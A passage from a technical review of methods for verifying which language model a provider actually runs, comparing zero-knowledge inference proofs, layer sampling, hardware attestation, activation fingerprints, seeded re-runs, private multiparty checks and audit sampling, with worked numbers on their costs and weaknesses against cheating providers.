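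*NANOZK* also lets an auditor check only some of the layers, which it calls a "strict relaxation" of its security definition. An auditor who checks 6 of 12 layers at random has a 50% chance of catching a provider that cheated in one layer, and a 91% chance if the provider cheated in three. Ten independent audits would have a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that always cheats in one layer. That may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the chance of missing the cheating is still far higher than $3 \times 10^{-37}$.

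Choosing layers by their sensitivity, as *NANOZK* proposes, makes the choice easier to predict. With half the layers checked, the unchecked half still accounts for 14% of the total sensitivity in TinyLlama and 38% in Microsoft's Phi-2. These percentages also understate the risk. The sensitivity scores agree well with the effect of small random changes to the weights, but a cheating provider can commit to any activations it likes as the output of an unchecked layer, and later checked layers will process them correctly.

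An auditor that can't check every layer should pick layers at random itself, and only after the provider has committed to all the values passed between layers. If a hash of the provider's messages selected half the layers instead, a provider that cheated in one layer would need only about two attempts to find messages whose hash leaves that layer unchecked.

### The slack in a softmax row

Systems that tolerate small deviations prove only that $y$ is one of several acceptable outputs. For example, zkLLM allows the sum of each row of attention weights to differ from 1 by up to $\varepsilon$. Apart from rounding, a dishonest prover can therefore multiply a whole row by $1 + \delta$, for any $\delta$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which changes that head's output at that position by the same factor.

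To see how this could affect the choice of a token, look at the last layer and ignore the steps after attention. Let $g_h$ be the amount that head $h$ contributes to the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. The prover can change the gap by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_h |g_h|.$$

With 40 heads, contributions of at most 0.5 each and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $40 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. If the gap is larger than 0.2, this slack alone can't change the token.

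The effect of changes in earlier layers is harder to bound. For a text of 2,048 tokens, Llama-2-13B has 3.3 million rows, and the prover can choose a different $\delta$ for each. Later layers may amplify the resulting changes. If each of 40 layers could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the worst case would be a factor of 11 million. A bound that large is useless, even though real changes are probably far smaller.

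A designer can reduce the tolerance by using finer tables. With one full table of exponentials, the error bound from the previous section is inversely proportional to the square root of the output scale, so reducing the tolerance to a tenth requires a scale 100 times as large.

Another option is to require the prover to show a margin, $\ell_t - \ell_j \ge \Delta$ instead of $\ell_t - \ell_j \ge 0$, for every other token $j$. This takes no more lookups. If the slack (Sable has none) can't move any score by as much as $\Delta/2$, the choice is certain. An honest prover would have to report near ties as unproved, and the designer has to estimate $\Delta$ from experiments if there is no useful worst-case bound.

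### What stays secret

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights and intermediate values, but not necessarily the architecture. Sun and colleagues assume that the company has already described the model's structure in a technical report. The statement being proved also makes the lookup tables and quantization scales public, which reveals roughly how large the activations get. Cong and colleagues hide the architecture too, by representing the network as a graph of matrix operations and using a second proof to show that the first is valid without revealing the graph. When the architecture is hidden, the commitment has to fix it as well as the weights, or the provider could pick a convenient network for each request.

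A proof also doesn't prevent competitors from learning about the model through its outputs. They can train their own models on its replies, a practice called distillation, and Constantin notes that AI companies have accused rivals of doing so on a large scale this year.

The outputs can reveal part of the model, depending on what the provider publishes. Because zkLLM doesn't prove the choice of tokens, a verifier who wants to check that choice needs the scores for the whole vocabulary. In Llama-2-13B, the last matrix product turns 5,120 numbers into 32,000 scores, so all possible score lists lie in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Apart from rounding, the scores from three texts of 2,048 tokens would typically determine that space. The verifier would then know the model's width and, up to multiplication by an unknown 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, its output matrix. A provider can avoid this by publishing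 only the tokens and proving that it chose them correctly.

The provider sees the customer's prompt because it has to run the model on it. *NANOZK* can hide the prompt from an outside auditor, who then sees only a commitment to it. If the commitment were a plain hash of the embedded prompt, an auditor who knew the embedding table could discover a prompt that is easy to guess by hashing likely prompts and comparing the results. Adding a random string to the commitment prevents this.

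Hiding the prompt from the provider requires other techniques. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers. In multiparty computation, several servers each hold a random-looking share of the prompt. Modulo 97, the number 12 can be split into the shares 50 and 59. To multiply 12 by 3, the servers multiply their shares separately and get 53 and 80, which add up to the correct product, 36, modulo 97. Non-arithmetic operations require the servers to exchange messages, and Pal and colleagues note that this communication makes up a large part of the overhead. Neither technique gives an outside auditor evidence that the claimed model ran, so a customer who wants both a hidden prompt and that evidence needs to combine one of them with a proof.

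Finally, zkLLM assumes that the verifier reports the result honestly. In an interactive proof, a regulator could falsely announce that a company's proof had failed, and the company would have trouble disproving this. A transcript of the exchange wouldn't prove the company right, because two parties who agreed on the challenges beforehand could fake one. The Fiat–Shamir transform solves this by letting anyone recheck the proof. It also prevents the verifier from choosing special challenges to extract information.

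### The assumptions behind the commitments

A commitment is only as strong as the mathematical problem it relies on. zkLLM and *NANOZK* use discrete logarithms, and FlashProve uses hash functions:

| | Discrete logarithms | Hash functions |
|---|---|---|
| To change the committed weights, an attacker must | Find a hidden relation between public points | Find two inputs with the same hash |
| Trusted setup | Not in zkLLM or *NANOZK* | No |
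| Large quantum computer | Breaks it | No efficient attack known |
| Secrecy of the committed weights | Holds against unlimited computing power | Depends on the hash function |

A quantum computer would let an attacker find how $G$ and $H$ are related in a Pedersen commitment $sG + rH$ to a single weight $s$. Suppose the attacker finds that $G = 5H$. With $s = 3$ and $r = 10$, the commitment is $25H$. But $s = 4$ and $r = 5$ also give $25H$, so the attacker can claim either weight. A provider with this ability could prove false statements about any model.

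The same example shows why the weights would stay secret. Every possible $s$ has an $r$ that produces the same commitment, so no computer, however powerful, can tell from the commitment alone which weight is inside. A future quantum computer would therefore allow new forgeries without exposing the weights in old Pedersen commitments. Old proofs would remain good evidence if a reliable timestamp showed that they predated the attack.

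Some discrete-logarithm schemes need a trusted setup. In a common one, the commitment to a polynomial $f$ depends only on its value at a secret point $\tau$. Anyone who kept $\tau$ could replace $f(X)$ with $f(X) + X - \tau$, which has the same value at $\tau$, and forge proofs without a quantum computer. To prevent this, many people usually contribute to $\tau$, so that it stays unknown if at least one of them destroys their part.

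Hash-based systems avoid the setup, and designers can use longer hashes to offset the modest speedup that quantum computers are known to give attackers. But FlashProve's Lean proofs, like any security proof of this kind, can't show that the hash function is secure. Discrete-logarithm systems that use the Fiat–Shamir transform also depend on a hash function, so a serious flaw in either the hash function or the discrete-logarithm assumption could break their soundness.

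## When is a zero-knowledge proof worth its cost against other ways of checking?

A zero-knowledge proof is worthwhile when the checker can't have the weights, doesn't trust the provider's hardware and must guard against deliberate cheating. A checker who has the weights can rerun the model, and one who trusts the hardware can rely on the chip to identify the software it is running. Statistical tests are usually enough against careless or crudely dishonest providers.

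### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change the program's memory. The hardware signs a certificate, or attestation, that identifies the software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the procedure. As the machine starts, a security chip hashes each stage of the software and reports a hash of the final result. A key server compares this hash with the expected one and releases the decryption keys only if they match. A client can also compare the reported hash with a published one before sending a prompt. If the attested program also checks a hash of the weights, the certificate identifies the model too.

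Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, attestation can hide the prompt from the provider, and *NANOZK* lists it as fast enough for replies in under a second. But the checker has to trust the chip's maker and its handling of the signing keys. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically don't suit models with several terabytes of weights. Anthropic's own design still relies on its cloud providers to secure the data center and the software that separates virtual machines.

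An attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two companies that sell attested inference. In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models inside the protected machine. SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and a bug in NEAR AI's proxy exposed them to outside requests. The hardware had correctly attested to the vulnerable software, and outside reviewers had noted the missing password in August. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Both cases put private prompts at risk, but an attacker who can run code inside such a machine could also change its replies.

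### Re-running the model

A checker who has the weights can run the finished prompt and reply through the model in one pass. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a model often reads text three to five times as fast as it generates it, so checking a reply takes less computation than producing it. But unless both sides use deterministic kernels, rounding differences rule out an exact comparison.

One solution is to compare fingerprints of the activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The checker recomputes the activations and accepts small differences. In tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision,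 with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantization, so the perfect score probably depends on which changes were tested. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that shrinks them to a few numbers while roughly preserving distances. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens.

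Neither fingerprint shows that the large model generated the reply. A provider could generate the text with a small model, then run the large one over it once to get valid fingerprints. The provider would still save money, because processing existing text takes less computation than generating it.

Token-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, checks the output tokens. It uses a common sampling method in which the provider adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same seed gets the same noise. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9 at temperature 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should pick the second token. If it returns the first, the checker records a gap of 0.3. An honest provider's token differs from the checker's only when two totals are nearly equal, so the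 gap is tiny. A provider that uses a different model produces larger gaps more often.

In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the checker. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting keys and values stored in 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest baseline included different graphics processors, but it could when the provider and checker used the same setup.

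### Opening random parts of the computation

The provider can also commit to all intermediate values and let the checker inspect a few. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider puts the values into a Merkle tree and opens a small number of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proofs are moderately larger.

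The protocol gives up soundness in return. Suppose a forward pass produces a million values and the checker examines 100. If one value is false, the checker finds it with probability 0.01%. If a tenth of them are false, the probability is 99.997%. The method is therefore safe only if a provider that ran a different model can't construct a record that looks right almost everywhere. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and an image-recognition network. Every attack they tried failed, including one that used gradient descent to reconstruct a plausible record, but an attack they didn't try might still work.

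They also describe a protocol for two competing servers. If the servers disagree about a result, they compare their records at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of the part where they still differ, and so on. For a computation of a million steps, 20 rounds isolate a single step for the checker to judge. As Song notes, this approach requires at least one honest server.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another light check, which adds 0.97% to Llama-2-13B inference time. The check needs a trusted setup and a large enough share of the verifiers to be honest, and it does not prove that the whole inference is correct.

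### Checks inside a private computation

In multiparty computation, several servers share the work and none of them can read the prompt. Pal and colleagues use this secrecy to verify the model. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt, and the attention mask prevents them from affecting the other tokens. The servers return scores for every position, and the user compares those at the hidden positions with values a trusted party computed in advance. The total difference was at most 10.9 in honest runs and at least 471 when the model had been fine-tuned for a single step.

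Servers that can see the positions but not their contents could process only half of them and still have about a one in eight chance of including all three hidden tokens. A second protocol therefore also adds one of 100 noise patterns to the prompt's embeddings, and a small trained network identifies the pattern from the output at each position. Servers that skip a position have at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But the network is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest run on a 128-token prompt would pass at every position only 28% of the time.

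The second protocol took 22.1 seconds for one token of Llama-2-7B when used with SIGMA, a two-party system, while zkLLM took 369.7 seconds. Pal and colleagues describe the speedup as about 15-fold.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also splits the work between two servers. Its protocol assumes that either server may cheat but that the two don't collude. The client checks the result with information that the model's owner posts alongside the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, which doesn't verify anything by itself, and the servers do no more work than the original model requires. A client needs 179 MB of local storage to use Llama-2-70B this way, compared with 140 GB to run it locally.

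### The methods side by side

| Method | What the checker must trust | Who needs the weights | Added work | What a cheat would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, the attested software, physical security | The protected server | Small | Exploit the software, attack the chip or get around the protected mode |
| Activation fingerprints | The checker's own copy of the model | Provider and checker | About 8 bytes per token, and one pass by the checker | Run the right model over text from another source |
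| Re-run with a shared seed | The checker's own copy of the model | Provider and checker | One pass by the checker | Stay within the numerical noise |
| Random openings | Experiments on how models differ | Provider | Milliseconds | Construct a record that looks right almost everywhere |
| Hidden tokens in a private computation | Servers that don't all collude, precomputed values | Anyone, since they are public | 22 s per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | Guess the tokens' positions and the noise |
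| Two-server outsourcing | Servers that don't collude, the owner's posted data | Anyone, since they are public | A second server | Collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptographic assumptions and the verifier software | Provider | About 72 times the GPU time of reading the text, for FlashProve | Break the assumptions or find a flaw in the system |

The published speed advantages of several of these methods are out of date. Pal and colleagues ran zkLLM once for every generated token, so a 100-token reply took 35,860 seconds, compared with 2,260 seconds for their own private computation protocol. A transcript proof covers the prompt and the full reply in one pass. For the same model, zkLLM takes 620 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens, and the prompt and reply in this test total 228 tokens. With a transcript proof, even zkLLM, a 2024 system, would probably have been faster than their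 protocol for replies of more than about 20 tokens.

FlashProve widens the gap by proving a 1,024-token window in 59 seconds, or 9.2 seconds per request in a batch. It does this for a model with more than twice as many active parameters, though on a newer graphics processor. If the protocol by Gupta and colleagues kept its speedup over SIGMA on Llama-2-7B, it would need roughly 160 to 205 seconds for the 100-token reply, still slower than FlashProve. Private computation is therefore no longer a faster substitute for zero-knowledge proofs, but it remains useful for hiding the prompt.

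The lightest checks are still faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but the gap has shrunk. *TensorCommitments* reports 98.6 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM, a factor of about 8,000. FlashProve takes 9.2 seconds, which reduces the factor to about 93, ignoring the differences in model and hardware.

### Proving a random sample of requests

A provider doesn't have to prove every reply. Suppose it swaps the model in 1% of requests, and an auditor picks $k$ requests at random and demands proofs. The chance that at least one of them is a swapped request is

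$$1 - 0.99^k,$$

which reaches 95% at $k = 299$. The number depends on the share of swapped requests and hardly at all on the total:

| Share of requests swapped | Proofs for a 95% chance | Proofs for a 99% chance | Time for the 95% sample on one H100, at 9.2 s per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.2 days |

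If the provider handles a million requests, 300 proofs cover 0.03% of them. If each proof takes 72 times as much GPU time as answering the request, the proofs add an average of $0.0003 \times 72$, or about 2.2%, to the GPU time per request. Proving every request would add 7,200%. For a small service with 10,000 requests, the same 300 proofs would add 216%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks the requests after the provider has sent its replies. If half of a computation is wrong, five random samples find an error with 97% probability. But if the choice came from a hash of the provider's own data, the provider could retry until the sample was favorable. Song's non-interactive system therefore uses 105 samples for each of three parts of the check, which leaves an error probability below $2^{-40}$ even after $2^{64}$ attempts.

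Honest replies also have to pass every time for a single failure to prove cheating. If 1% of them failed because the integer model disagreed with the served one, an auditor who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, and would have to compare failure rates instead. Serving the integer model avoids these false alarms. Statistical checks have to tolerate some, and Karvonen and colleagues set their detectors to allow them in 1% of honest batches.

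Sampling is good at catching a provider that cheats regularly to save money, but it's nearly useless against an attacker who changes one important reply. If 300 of a million replies are proved, the chance of catching that one is 0.03%.

### Is a statistical check enough?

An auditor who needs to check only a random sample of requests can rerun them in about one seventy-second of the GPU time it would take to prove them. Many real failures are large, and some are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some matched a reference version's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from sampling the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. FlashProve would be poorly suited to finding such a bug in ordinary traffic, since it doesn't cover random sampling or requests longer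 than 1,024 tokens. Token-DiFR works with the floating-point model that customers use and requires no changes to the serving software.

The main reason to use a cryptographic proof is that an adversary may know how the check works. Researchers can only test a statistical check against attacks they have thought of. For example, a checker without the seed might measure how likely the replies are under the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average for its replies matched the correct model's, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still worked against the same attack, but a better one might defeat it. A soundness theorem covers every efficient attack on the protocol, including those nobody has thought of yet.

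Secret weights are the other strong reason to use a zero-knowledge proof. Fingerprints and re-runs require a second copy of the model, which a company won't give to its customers. Attestation doesn't need a second copy, but Song points out that it ties the provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A proof works on any hardware, and anyone can recheck it later.

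Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different checkers. The second is weaker when the provider serves a floating-point model, because a theorem about the integer model supports few conclusions about replies that the provider can't prove.

### Checking a routing service

For an open-weight model, a customer who suspects a routing service can rerun a sample of replies or pay someone else to. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that running current models costs a few dollars per million tokens, so checking 300 requests of 1,000 tokens would cost about a dollar. Rerunning already works without a shared seed at temperature zero, and they tried it on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. But a dishonest company could use the right model only for requests at temperature zero, so a reliable check needs a seed that the customer can set and a published sampling procedure.

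With a closed model, the right check depends on whom the customer distrusts. If the customer trusts the developer but not the router, the developer can put an ordinary digital signature on each prompt and reply. The router can't forge the signature, and signing takes almost no computation. A signature doesn't help if the developer itself may be swapping models, because it could sign the substitute's replies too. In that case the customer needs attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

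### Confirming which model is deployed

An outside evaluator usually can't re-run a closed model because it has no access to the weights. If the developer has committed to the weights, the evaluator can send requests from ordinary customer accounts and ask for proofs only after the replies arrive. A few hundred proofs are enough to detect a different model being swapped in for 1% of such requests. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this case because the number of requests is small and the evaluator has reason not to rely on the developer's servers.

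Attestation fits better than a zero-knowledge proof if the test questions are secret. A developer has to see a question to prove the answer, but with attested hardware only the protected program has access to it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes OpenMined's work on audits that keep both the developer's model and the auditor's questions private. Some of those questions may be classified.

### Detecting tampering inside a laboratory

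A laboratory has its own weights, so it can check its traffic by rerunning it on a separate, well-guarded machine. It should check every reply, since an attacker may change only a few. At the reading speeds given above, rerunning every reply would take about a fifth to a third as much work as generating them, while proving every reply would take many times as much work as generating them.

But the second machine needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target, and an insider who controls it could report that every check passed. A proof avoids both problems because several people can check it on ordinary computers that hold no secrets. Proofs therefore make sense for a small number of sensitive replies, such as a model's approval of changes to security software. With either method, the laboratory has to hold back a reply until the check is complete if it wants to prevent harm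 rather than discover it afterwards.

### Checking that only approved models are served

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that international agreements on AI can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Constantin links FlashProve to this debate, in particular to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace the development of frontier models. A regulator could keep a list of approved commitments and demand proofs for randomly chosen requests, but these checks would miss any requests the provider left out of its records.

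The regulator therefore also needs evidence about the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes several possibilities, including secure logs of inputs and outputs, sensors that measure power use, and memory tests. In a memory test, the regulator could send a chip random data to store and return on demand, which would leave no room for a hidden model.

With such a log, a national regulator with the legal power to inspect a company could rerun sampled requests inside the company's building, so the weights would never leave it. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful between rival states, because neither would want to show the other its weights. According to the workshop summary, attestation alone is probably insufficient when a hostile state controls the data center.
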